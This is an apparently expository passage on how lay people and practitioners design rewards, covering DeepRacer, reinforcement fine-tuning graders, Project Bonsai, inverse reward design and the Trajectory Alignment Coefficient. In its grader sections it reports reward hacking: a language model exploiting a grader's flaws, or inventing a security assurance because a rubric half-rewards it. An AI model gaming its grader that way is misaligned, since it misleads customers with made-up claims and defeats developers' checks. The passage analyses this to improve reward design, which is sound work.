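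There seems to be no published study of what DeepRacer learners get wrong, only anecdotal evidence. In *How to increase the speed of a deep racer car*, a thread on AWS's question forum, one respondent complains that many people reward the car for its speed and end up with a slower car. The complaint is right when they add speed to another reward given at each step, because a slow car takes more steps to finish a lap and so collects the other reward more often. If speed is the only reward, its total over a lap measures the distance travelled, so without discounting, a fast lap and a slow lap earn the same.

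*MicroRacer* (2022), which presents a rival teaching environment, argues that DeepRacer lets users change little besides the rewards, and that manipulating rewards is a bad and easily biased way to teach a behaviour. The first criticism is out of date, since learners can now also change the algorithm, sensors and available actions. The second is stronger, given AWS's own samples, although a learner who designs a reward carefully and gets a slow car also learns something about reward design.

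AWS removed DeepRacer from its online console on December 15, 2025, and the cars are no longer sold on Amazon. AWS says people can still install an open-source version in their own AWS accounts. This is reasonable for a university but much harder for a curious beginner.

### Graders for language models

Reinforcement fine-tuning applies the same idea to a language model that already works. A developer supplies a set of prompts and a grader, which is the reward function. For each prompt, the model produces several answers, the grader gives each one a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

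The grader usually scores a complete answer once, so the developer largely avoids having to work out how rewards add up over a run, and the model can't collect extra small rewards by taking longer. Choosing what to measure and how much each part should count is still just as hard.

OpenAI's *Graders* describes several kinds of grader. The simplest checks whether an answer matches a reference text. Others measure how similar two texts are, or run the developer's Python code. For answers that code cannot judge, the developer writes a *rubric*, marking instructions in ordinary language, and a second language model applies it. A formula can combine several graders into one score.

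A rubric is the closest thing in these products to a reward function that a lay person could write. Writing the marking instructions takes no programming, but they can go wrong in familiar ways, as OpenAI's example shows.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a model that answers customers' questions about a fictional company's security policy. The model replies "yes", "no" or "needs review" and explains its reply. Its reward is the average of two scores. The reply scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the explanation scores between 0 and 1 on a rubric.

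Suppose a customer asks whether the company encrypts data while sending it. The policy doesn't say, so the right verdict is "needs review". One of the rubric's sample explanations states that the company does encrypt such data, and the rubric awards it 0.5 for being partly correct. Here is how three answers with the right verdict would score, if a blank explanation earns nothing:

| Explanation | Verdict | Explanation | Total |
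|---|---|---|---|
| Says the policy doesn't settle the question | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Claims that the company encrypts the data | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Left blank | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

A model that cannot yet write the first explanation scores higher if it invents a security assurance than if it writes nothing. The rubric also says made-up policy details should get 0, so the marking model has conflicting instructions. Changing the sample's mark from 0.5 to 0 would remove the conflict.

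The half marks follow OpenAI's advice to produce a smooth score instead of a pass or fail, so that the training algorithm can detect which changes are improvements. OpenAI also warns that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way. Choosing between a pass-or-fail score and a smooth one is the same choice as between sparse and dense rewards, with the same risks.

### What the service checks

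Before training, a developer can have OpenAI's service check a grader for setup errors and can run the grader on a sample answer to see the score. If a grader's Python code crashes, the answer gets a score of 0. During training, the service reports the average score from each grader and counts errors separately, so the developer can tell a broken grader from a bad model.

These checks can show that a grader runs. To find out whether it gives good marks, OpenAI recommends collecting answers that human experts have already ranked and checking that the grader ranks them in the same order. Knox and colleagues proposed much the same test for driving rewards. The test depends on experts agreeing, and OpenAI suggests reconsidering the task if qualified people working independently don't reach the same answer.

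OpenAI warns that models can learn to exploit weaknesses in a grader, which it calls "grader hacking". A model that does this scores well with the grader but badly with human experts, so a rising score during training does not rule it out. OpenAI tells developers to inspect the finished model's answers to a representative set of prompts and to make the grader hard to exploit, but it gives little detail on how to do the latter.

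The way the service selects models could make the problem worse. During training, it saves copies of the model and keeps the three with the highest average scores on a set of test prompts. If the model has found a flaw in the grader, the copies that exploit it most successfully are likely to be kept. OpenAI also screens finished models for harmful content in 13 categories, but an answer that wrongly promises encryption would not obviously fall into any of them.

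### Who writes graders, and where they still can

Amazon launched a similar service on Bedrock, its platform for AI models, in December 2025. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, developers write code that returns a score. For more subjective tasks, they can use another language model as a judge, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*. The service includes seven ready-made templates and a page where developers can try out the trained model, according to AWS's launch post.

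Templates reduce the code people have to write, but whoever made the template has already decided what to measure. For example, a template that checks only an answer's format will give full marks to nonsense in the right format.

In *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025), AWS advertises how much models improved over their original versions. That figure shows what training can do with a suitable reward, but it doesn't measure how often customers manage to write one.

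No user study seems to exist of people writing graders for either company's service. The researcher rgreenblatt tried OpenAI's version and, in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, called the interface and documentation "pretty reasonable", but that is one experienced person's opinion. The intended users are not lay people. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) is written for developers and machine learning practitioners who already know the company's tools.

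Mistakes can also be expensive. Microsoft sells its own version of the service, and according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a job pauses automatically when training and grading have cost $5,000. A developer who works by trial and error could pay for several such runs.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can start jobs only until January 6, 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended already, because it worked only with o4-mini, which OpenAI had scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

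### Project Bonsai's goals

Microsoft designed Project Bonsai for engineers who run industrial equipment and know it well but have no training in reinforcement learning. These engineers described a task in Inkling, a programming language made for the product. They could write a reward function or state goals, such as a condition to *avoid*, a state to *reach*, or a range of values to *drive* the system into and keep it within. The software turned these goals into a reward function and rules for ending a run.

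A simple hypothetical conversion, not Microsoft's formula, illustrates the work this saved. Suppose a tank holds too much liquid, and the engineer wants to drive the level down to a safe range and avoid an overflow. The software could subtract 1 point for every step the level is outside the range, and apply a penalty and end the run if the tank overflows.

The overflow penalty must be large enough that flooding the floor never scores better than draining the tank. If draining the tank takes 300 steps and each step loses one point, draining loses 300 points. If the tank can overflow after 20 steps, flooding loses 20 points plus the penalty. Without discounting, any penalty below 280 makes flooding the better choice. An engineer who writes "avoid overflow" doesn't have to do this calculation, but the software has to get it right for every tank.

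Inkling's "avoid" and "drive" goals also cover what happens during the task, unlike the goals in Rani and colleagues' study. No published user study appears to have compared Inkling's goals with rewards, so it is unknown whether engineers made fewer mistakes with the goals. Microsoft shut the product down in 2023.

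## Treating the user's numbers as evidence about what they want

DeepRacer, OpenAI's graders and Project Bonsai train a system on the objective the user wrote, including any mistakes in it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the user wants, and consider which situations the user had in mind when writing it.

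"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She designs a reward that works on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later comes across lava. Because Alice never thought of lava, the reward gives it a more or less arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in. A reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so her numbers are good evidence of what she wants for dirt and grass but no evidence of what she wants for lava.

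### From the written reward to the intended one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish the *proxy*, which is the reward the user writes, from the *true reward*, which would capture what the user wants. They assume that a user is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well on the true reward.

To turn this into a formula, suppose that rewards are weighted sums of features. Write p for the weights the user typed and w for a candidate for the true weights. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment if it followed p, and adds up each feature over the run, such as the number of steps on grass. These totals are f(p). Multiplying them by the candidate weights gives w · f(p), the return this behaviour would earn if w were the true reward. The probability that a person with true weights w would write p is then

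P(p | w) = exp(β w · f(p)) / Z(w)

The constant β measures how good the person is at designing rewards. At β = 0 they choose a proxy at random, and as β grows they more reliably choose one that works well. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · f(q)) over every proxy q they could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without it, a candidate that gives every behaviour a high reward would look likely for that reason alone.

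Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate, given what the user wrote:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · f(p)) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible the candidate was before the user wrote anything, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The user's numbers enter the formula only through f(p), the behaviour they lead to. Two different sets of numbers therefore lead to the same conclusion if they produce the same behaviour in training.

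### A hall with wet paint

In a made-up example, a robot can cross a hall by taking four steps over carpet or six over tile. The user gives −1 for each step on tile and −2 for each step on carpet. The list of features also includes wet paint, which the user ignores and leaves at 0. The robot takes the tile route, as the user wanted, because its total of −6 is better than the carpet route's −8.

Suppose the true reward for tile is certainly −1, but carpet could be −1 or −2 and wet paint 0 or −10. That makes four candidates, all equally plausible at first, and the user could have written any of them. With β = 1, the formula gives:

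| Candidate for the true reward | Tile route | Carpet route | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| carpet −2, paint 0 | −6 | −8 | 44% |
| carpet −2, paint −10 | −6 | −8 | 44% |
| carpet −1, paint 0 | −6 | −4 | 6% |
| carpet −1, paint −10 | −6 | −4 | 6% |

The first probability is e⁻⁶ / (2e⁻⁶ + 2e⁻⁸), because two of the four possible proxies send the robot over the tile and two send it over the carpet. The probability that the true value of carpet is −2 rises from 50% to 88%. The probability that the true value of wet paint is −10 stays at 50%, even though the user typed 0.

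Now someone paints part of another hall. The direct route has two steps on tile and one in wet paint, and the detour has eight steps on tile. What the robot does depends on how it uses the probabilities:

| The robot plans with | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user's numbers | −2 | −8 | through the paint |
| the average of the candidates | −7 | −8 | through the paint |
| the worst candidate for each route | −12 | −8 | detour |

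The robot stays out of the paint only if it also plans cautiously. Averaging ignores the uncertainty and treats the penalty for paint as exactly 5. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent that learns from demonstrations is unsure about one tile. If the agent plans with the average reward, it crosses the tile, because the expected return is 8.0 for crossing and 5.2 for going around. If it subtracts two standard deviations for uncertainty, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and it goes around.

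Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning, but its choices can depend on the reward's zero point, which is usually arbitrary. If the features happen to give one option a score of 0 under every candidate reward function, a worst-case planner picks that option unless the alternative scores higher under every candidate. The team avoided this by measuring rewards relative to the robot's behaviour in training, which worked best in their preliminary tests.

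The main experiment used rewards chosen on maps without lava, then tested the robot on maps that were 5% lava. Robots that optimized the reward as written often drove into the lava. Robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning avoided it reliably when they had a feature for each terrain, and largely avoided it when they had only raw sensor readings. They did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target.

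No user wrote any of these rewards. The researchers picked some and drew others at random. They also pointed out that a cautious robot would avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as well as bad ones, and they thought it would be better for the robot to ask.

### Setting the sliders for one environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same inference to make rewards easier to write. Someone who tunes a single reward for several environments often fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment and breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate reward for each environment and used software to merge them.

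The merging multiplies the evidence from each reward:

P(w | p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(p₁ | w) × … × P(pₙ | w)

Each factor is P(p | w), computed in the environment for which the person wrote that reward. Multiplying the factors assumes that a person's mistakes in one environment are unrelated to their mistakes in another.

Suppose the user of the hallway robot writes a second reward for the painted hall, with carpet at −1 and wet paint at −10, and the robot takes the detour. That hall has no carpet, so the −1 doesn't affect the robot's behaviour and provides no evidence about what the user wants. Multiplying the evidence from both rewards gives average weights of about −1.9 for carpet and −10 for paint, which work in both halls. Averaging the two sets of slider values would give −1.5 and −5. The robot would then walk through the paint again, and in the first hall it would have no preference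 between tile and carpet.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They did not select for technical training, so most participants were probably lay people. In the first study, 30 people used sliders to set the rewards for different terrains in five grid worlds. Everyone did this twice, first with a separate reward for each world and then with a single reward for all five worlds, which they saw together. Ratner and colleagues think this order may have put the separate rewards at a slight disadvantage, since people had practised by the time they wrote the single reward.

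In the second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The weights covered the arm's distance from the person's head and torso, the vase and the table. Participants could simulate the arm's path after changing a weight. This time the order varied.

Both studies measured *regret*, the difference between the true reward the robot could have earned and what it did earn. In the grid worlds, Ratner and colleagues calculated it on 100 new maps. The F values below compare the difference between the two methods with the random variation in the data, so a larger F is stronger evidence of a real difference.

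| Advantage of separate rewards | Grid worlds (30 people) | Robot arm (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower regret | F(1,30) = 10.32, p < 0.01 | F(1,59) = 38.66, p < 0.0001 |
| Less time | F(1,30) = 4.61, p = 0.04 | F(1,59) = 10.97, p < 0.01 |
| Easier to use | F(1,30) = 33.63, p < 0.0001 | F(1,59) = 40.76, p < 0.0001 |

On average across the two studies, people took 51.4% less time with separate rewards than with a single joint reward, and regret was 69.8% lower. Part of the drop in regret could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the joint rewards. This helped, but the separate rewards still did significantly better.

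The 51.4% comes from environments that suited the method. In three further studies, with 80 people each and varied grid worlds, separate rewards reduced time by an average of 25.7% and regret by an average of 43.6%. They were clearly better when each world contained three or four of the five terrains. The two methods did about equally well when every world contained all five, so that people had to weigh them all against one another each time, and when each world contained only two, which made either method easy. The saving in time was significant with five worlds but not with three, seven or nine.

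One of these studies also found that rewards take longer to tune but lead to lower regret in worlds where few rewards produce the right path. When only a few rewards work, finding one greatly narrows down what the true reward could be. The worlds where rewards are easiest to tune may therefore be the least useful for teaching a robot.

These studies are some of the best evidence that an interface can help people without special training set reward weights. But the researchers made the job easier by choosing the features and showing participants the path the robot should take, so they only had to match it. At home, users would first have to decide what they wanted. Ratner and colleagues planned to test that, but no such study with lay people seems to have followed.

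### Showing the designer where a draft fails

Someone who writes a reward for each environment still has to know which environments to try, because a few convenient ones may not reveal any problems.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the software ask the designer which of several reward functions produces the best behaviour in the training environment. The software selects the question expected to reduce its uncertainty the most, as *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains. This method did substantially better than plain inverse reward design in new environments.

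*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the software choose the environment instead. The software keeps a sample of candidates for the true reward and estimates, for each of many possible environments, how much the designer's next reward would narrow down the candidates. It then shows the designer the most informative environment, and the designer revises the reward or writes a new one for that environment alone. In the hallway example, the software would choose the painted hall over another hall with only tile and carpet, which would reveal little, because the designer's response to the painted hall would show how the robot should treat paint.

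He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task, in which a car has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward has six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution took part over Zoom. They spent ten minutes getting to know the features, then designed rewards over four rounds with each of three methods. The methods differed in whether the software chose the most informative scene, the most crowded scene or a random one.

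The researchers had no true reward to compare against, so they counted faults such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards from the informative scenes led to the fewest faults in new traffic. He and Dragan give no significance test for this result, although in tests with simulated designers the method did significantly better than the alternatives.

Crowded scenes were less useful because they tended to repeat difficulties that earlier drafts had already handled. One informative scene was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash. In other informative scenes, the car narrowly missed an obstacle without breaking any of the researchers' rules, and experts rated these near misses among the clearest failures.

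This sort of help could suit lay users, who may not know what a difficult case looks like, but the study didn't include any lay users. The method also takes a lot of computing, because for every question the software has to work out what the robot would do under each candidate reward in each candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, that is 100,000 planning problems. At 0.05 seconds each, the typical time in Ayalew and Wang's four-room house, the user would wait about 83 minutes for the next question. He and Dragan's software could solve many of these problems at once, but they note that this isn't possible for planning problems in general.

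### What the robot would infer from P25

These methods all assume that people choose numbers based on the behaviour those numbers will produce. But most of the experts whom Booth and colleagues studied scored each state by how good it is. P25, for example, wanted the agent to eat, but wrote a reward under which the best policy when the food is far away is to stay at the water and drink.

What would inverse reward design make of P25's numbers? Consider just two candidates for what P25 wants: one point for every step on which the agent is fed, or one point for every step on which it is not thirsty. Suppose the two are equally plausible at first, and the agent can either stay at the water or keep fetching food. The earlier estimates for Hungry Thirsty, over a run of 200 steps and with β = 0.1, then give roughly:

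| Distance from water to food | What P25's reward produces | P25 wants it fed | P25 wants it not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | fetches food | 97% | 3% |
| 9 steps | stays at the water | 1% | 99% |

P25 and the four numbers are the same in both rows. In the second row, the method interprets an oversight as something the user wanted. Assuming that people are worse at designing rewards makes the robot less confident in this error but doesn't correct it. With β = 0.01, the result in the second row still favours thirst by 63% to 37%.

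Writing more rewards might not help either. Merging them treats a person's mistakes as unrelated, but someone who always ranks states will make the same kind of mistake in every layout, so each additional reward will make the robot more certain of the wrong answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves out systematic errors like this and planned to study them with people.

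The assumption is much safer if the user has watched the resulting behaviour and approved it. Ratner and colleagues' participants could do that because the arm's path appeared after each change, which probably explains some of their success. If every change means hours of training, people will submit rewards they have not properly checked. The robot would then need to know which environments the user had tested, since a layout the user never looked at provides no evidence that the robot's behaviour there was acceptable.

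The user may also misunderstand the world. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A user who has mixed up the switches will reward the wrong one. They argue that no reward could both look right to this user and produce the right behaviour, so it makes no sense to search for the user's single true reward.

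This conclusion depends on the example attaching rewards to actions. The robot can earn a reward only for pressing a switch, because it cannot act once it reaches either final state. A reward for reaching the safe state would look right to the user and work whichever switch leads there. The example therefore supports letting people score outcomes more than it supports giving up on true rewards. It still shows why scoring actions is risky for users who don't know exactly what each action does.

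Mechergui and Sreedharan's method uses the written reward to work out which states the user may want the robot to visit or avoid. When the robot cannot satisfy all these possible wishes, it asks the user about particular states. In small grid worlds, it needed between about one and 14 questions on average. It met every expectation, given truthful answers and an accurate account of what the user believed. A version of inverse reward design usually violated at least one expectation, but Mechergui and Sreedharan had replaced its distribution over rewards with a single fixed reward, which removed the uncertainty that makes the robot careful. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the original method would have done.

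The methods also need features that cover what the user cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if their robot's only terrain features had been colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would have come close to the true reward.

### Successors that ask for comparisons

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes how language models now automate much of the work of proposing and revising rewards. Several recent methods that still involve a person ask that person to compare behaviours instead of writing more numbers.

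Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the user's draft reward function and learn a correction to add to it. They point out that inverse reward design, unlike their method, needs a draft that already produces nearly optimal behaviour. Their method trains an agent on the draft and pairs its behaviour with that of a reference policy, for example one that imitates human drivers. A person says which of the two they prefer, the software adjusts the correction, and the process repeats.

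The software mostly leaves the draft alone where it already matches the user's preferences. Where it doesn't, the software tends to lower the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raise it for the better one. This suits drafts that give too much reward, like the one that gave the coffee robot a point for every step near the person. It might also help P25, who would presumably prefer an agent that fetches food to one that never leaves the water.

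Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, each with a bad draft reward function. In one, the draft rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, and they learned to block a slip road so that no other cars could join the motorway. The repaired reward functions matched or beat every competing method on all four tasks, and the method generally needed fewer comparisons. But the preferences were simulated using the true reward, so the study doesn't show how well people could provide them.

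Other researchers have developed both the cautious planning and the choice of environments further. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains agents against a set of plausible rewards instead of one draft. *CRED* (2026) resembles He and Dragan's method, but it designs environments rather than selecting them, and it uses them to ask which of two trajectories a person prefers.

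People may not compare trajectories the way the software assumes, any more than they choose numbers that way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model. In three studies, it showed participants quantities from the model, trained them to use the model, or reworded the questions. Each intervention brought participants' answers significantly closer to those the model predicts.

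*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations instead of a written reward. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup level but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot keeps what it learned about the cup's angle, discards what it inferred about distance, and asks the user to choose between trajectories that differ in that distance.

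In a study with 12 people, both the targeted questions and a sentence telling people which feature to focus on significantly improved the reward the robot learned. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers had told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the benefit might be smaller in practice, when the robot has to work this out itself. Not everyone liked the guidance. One participant preferred to balance the features, and another was unsure how much to favour the named feature over the rest.

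## Showing users how well a draft reward matches preferred behaviour

Comparisons between behaviours can also be used to score a reward function while someone is still writing it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues proposed one such score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a draft reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. In two small studies, neither of which included lay users, practitioners chose and wrote better rewards with the score than without it.

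### Counting agreements

The person first ranks some trajectories, or says which is better in each of several pairs. The software then works out the return of each trajectory under the draft reward. A pair is *concordant* if the trajectory the person prefers also has the higher return, and *discordant* if it has the lower one. The score is Kendall's tau, the measure Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings, in a version that allows for ties:

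score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of concordant pairs and Q is the number of discordant pairs. X is the number of pairs that only the draft reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner ranks four trajectories, from best to worst, in the order of this table. The returns use a discount factor of 0.95 and three possible rewards for delivery:

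| Trajectory | Delivery earns 10 | Delivery earns 20 | Delivery earns 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers at once | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| Hovers for 10 steps, then delivers | 14 | 20 | 20.6 |
| Hovers forever | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Never comes near | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **0** | **0.71** | **1** |

Four trajectories make six pairs. With the original reward of 10, the draft correctly ranks the three pairs that include the absent robot and incorrectly ranks the other three, so the score is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. With a reward of 20, it ties the other three, which gives 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71. With a reward of 21, it ranks all six correctly.

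The owner would have learned from a score of 0 that the draft reward was flawed before the robot hovered. The score also reflects the discount factor, which the owner may never see. But the score is 0 for every delivery reward from 1 to 19, so an owner who raises the reward from 10 to 15 sees no improvement and may decide that some other number is wrong.

The ranking can include gambles as well as single trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a reward under which a safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. That order is sensible, and with only these three outcomes the score would be 1. A fourth option could be a car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10%. Its average return is 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, but most people would rather leave it parked. One of the six pairs is now discordant, so the score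 falls to 4/6, or about 0.67. To fix this, the designer would have to set the return for a crash below −90.

### Why it needs no true reward and no training run

Several older measures evaluate a reward by comparing it with one known to be correct. They are of little use for a new task, because the user doesn't yet have a correct reward. Here the user's ranking replaces the correct reward.

The score needs no training run because the trajectories already exist. When the user changes a number, the software only has to add up the rewards again, which is almost instant. The score also doesn't depend on a learning algorithm, so a designer who relies on it is less likely to overfit the reward to a particular algorithm.

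Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping does not affect the score if all the trajectories start from the same state or the same distribution of states. For infinitely long trajectories, shaping then shifts every return by the same amount, so the ranking does not change. If the starting states differ, shaping can reverse the order of two trajectories.

Someone still has to supply varied trajectories, because a fault that appears in none of them cannot lower the score. For Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water task that Booth and colleagues gave to experts, Muslimani and colleagues took 12 runs from partly trained agents, four of them poor, four middling and four good. Over repeated draws, scores based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200. With 25 trajectories, the correlation was 0.93.

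### Choosing between two finished rewards

The first study tested whether the score helps people choose a reward function that someone else has written. Eleven practitioners read the rules of Hungry Thirsty and took a quiz, and most also played the game. They then studied a ranking of 12 trajectories, which they understood to come from a domain expert, and chose between pairs of reward functions. Each practitioner did this under three conditions: with only the two reward functions, with the score added, and with both the score and a plot of where the rankings differed.

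Some of the pairs looked very similar. One pair compared [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] with [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5], which differ only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. Agents trained on the first were fed for about 32 steps in a run of 200, and agents trained on the second for about one. The 1.5 is the same kind of mistake as P25's 0.3, a small reward that the agent can keep collecting at the water.

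| | Rewards only | With score | With score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 11.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

Without the score, 55% of the participants did no better than chance. Six people took longer without it and still chose worse, while three others got everything right without it. The differences in time were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and they exclude the time it takes to produce a ranking.

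The improvement in accuracy is large, but the test favoured the score. The researchers ranked the trajectories by the number of steps on which the agent was fed, rather than having a human expert rank them, and they judged the trained agents by the same measure. A participant could do well by picking the reward with the higher score without understanding either reward. The study shows that the score can identify the better reward when the ranking is perfect, but a real person's ranking would contain mistakes.

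Most participants (73%) liked the version with the plot best. Two people liked the score on its own least and complained that it lacked detail. The plot showed which trajectories the reward had put in the wrong place, which is closer to what someone needs to repair the reward.

### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. The weights applied to changes in the craft's distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact; the use of its side and main engines; and crashing and landing safely.

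This time the preferences came from a person. One of the researchers, acting as the domain expert, watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better clip in each. Participants saw 15 of the pairs. Every time they changed a weight, the software showed them the return of each trajectory, so they could check whether the one the expert preferred had the higher return. Six of them also saw the score. The control group of five could have worked out much the same information by counting, so the study tests the value of summarising it in one number.

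Nobody trained an agent during the session. Afterwards, Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on each participant's final weights and measured how often they came down with at least one leg on the pad:

| Group | Score of final weights | Landed on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Control | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Control | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
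| Control | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Saw the score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Saw the score | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Saw the score | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Saw the score | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Saw the score | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Saw the score | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The average success rate was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), though a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Only one of the five people in the control group succeeded, so one more success would have doubled that group's average.

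Workload was about 30% lower with the score (2.8 compared with 4.1), but the task was still laborious. Participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

The table also shows that a high-scoring reward does not guarantee an agent that lands well. One control participant's reward scored 0.68, but agents trained on it never landed on the pad, while another participant's reward scored 0.62 and produced agents that landed every time. Lunar Lander's default reward also scores only 0.62 against the expert's preferences, and agents trained on it landed on the pad every time.

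One reason is that the score measures how a reward ranks behaviours, not how easy the reward is to learn from. The participant with a score of 0.73 and a 17% success rate had set seven weights to zero and given 1,000 for a safe landing. This sparse reward ranks a landing above a crash, as the expert would, but it is hard to learn from.

The formula also penalises ties only lightly, and sparse rewards produce many of them. If the person has a preference in every pair, a reward that ties half of the pairs and ranks the rest correctly scores √0.5, or about 0.71. A reward with no ties would have to rank about 85% of the pairs correctly to score as much.

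Some of the other failures came from using the wrong sign. The distance feature is positive when the lander moves away from the pad, so a useful weight for it is normally negative. Two participants, one in each group, made the weight positive, and a third gave 20 points for crashing. None of their landers reached the pad. An interface could help lay users avoid this kind of mistake by asking whether the lander should approach the pad, then setting the sign itself.

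### Weights and ranges

Lunar Lander's default weights run from 0.03 for using the side engine to 100 for crashing. A crash happens once, while an engine can fire on hundreds of steps, so these weights don't mean that a crash matters about 3,000 times as much as fuel. If a user dislikes both equally and sets both weights to −1, a careful descent that fires the engines on 150 steps loses 150 points, while crashing without firing them loses one.

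A feature's effect on the outcome depends on its weight multiplied by how much the feature can vary between runs. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes its values 100 times larger, so its weight has to be 100 times smaller to have the same effect. A user who thinks of the weight as "how much I care about distance" has no reason to change it when the unit changes.

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options such as houses or job offers, also use weighted sums. They usually rescale each attribute so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 10. The wider an attribute's actual range, the larger its weight should be. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people changed their weights by less than they should have.

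Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives an example of the damage. A buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars differ by only $200, but rescaling stretches that gap to the full ten points. The totals below use Monat's weights:

| Car | Price | Weights not adjusted | Partly adjusted | Fully adjusted |
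|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

The Accord is better on everything except price, but it ranks last unless the buyer lowers the weight on price to reflect the narrow price range. The partial adjustment still leaves the Cavalier slightly ahead.

How much people adjust an attribute's weight to its range depends on the question they are asked. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount, von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34, according to Monat's review. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three kinds of question. The index was 0.12 when people rated importance. It was 0.62 for *swing weights*, where people judge how much it matters to move each attribute from its worst level to its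 best, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they traded one attribute off against another. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* later also found more adjustment with swing and trade-off questions than with direct ratios.

Studies disagree on whether people adjust their weights to the range of values. Monat cites one in which people did so for apartment rents, and another in which they did so only for unfamiliar, made-up scales. Monat thinks it is futile to fight people's habits, and suggests setting the ends of each scale at the best and worst values a person can imagine, so that ordinary importance weights make sense.

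None of these experiments involved reward functions, but users who set sliders labelled "speed", "comfort" and "safety" are making the kind of judgement that responds least to range. The trade-off questions that Shi and Knox propose look like a better choice. Rewards add a further difficulty because the range that matters is that of the total over a whole run, which depends on how long the run lasts.

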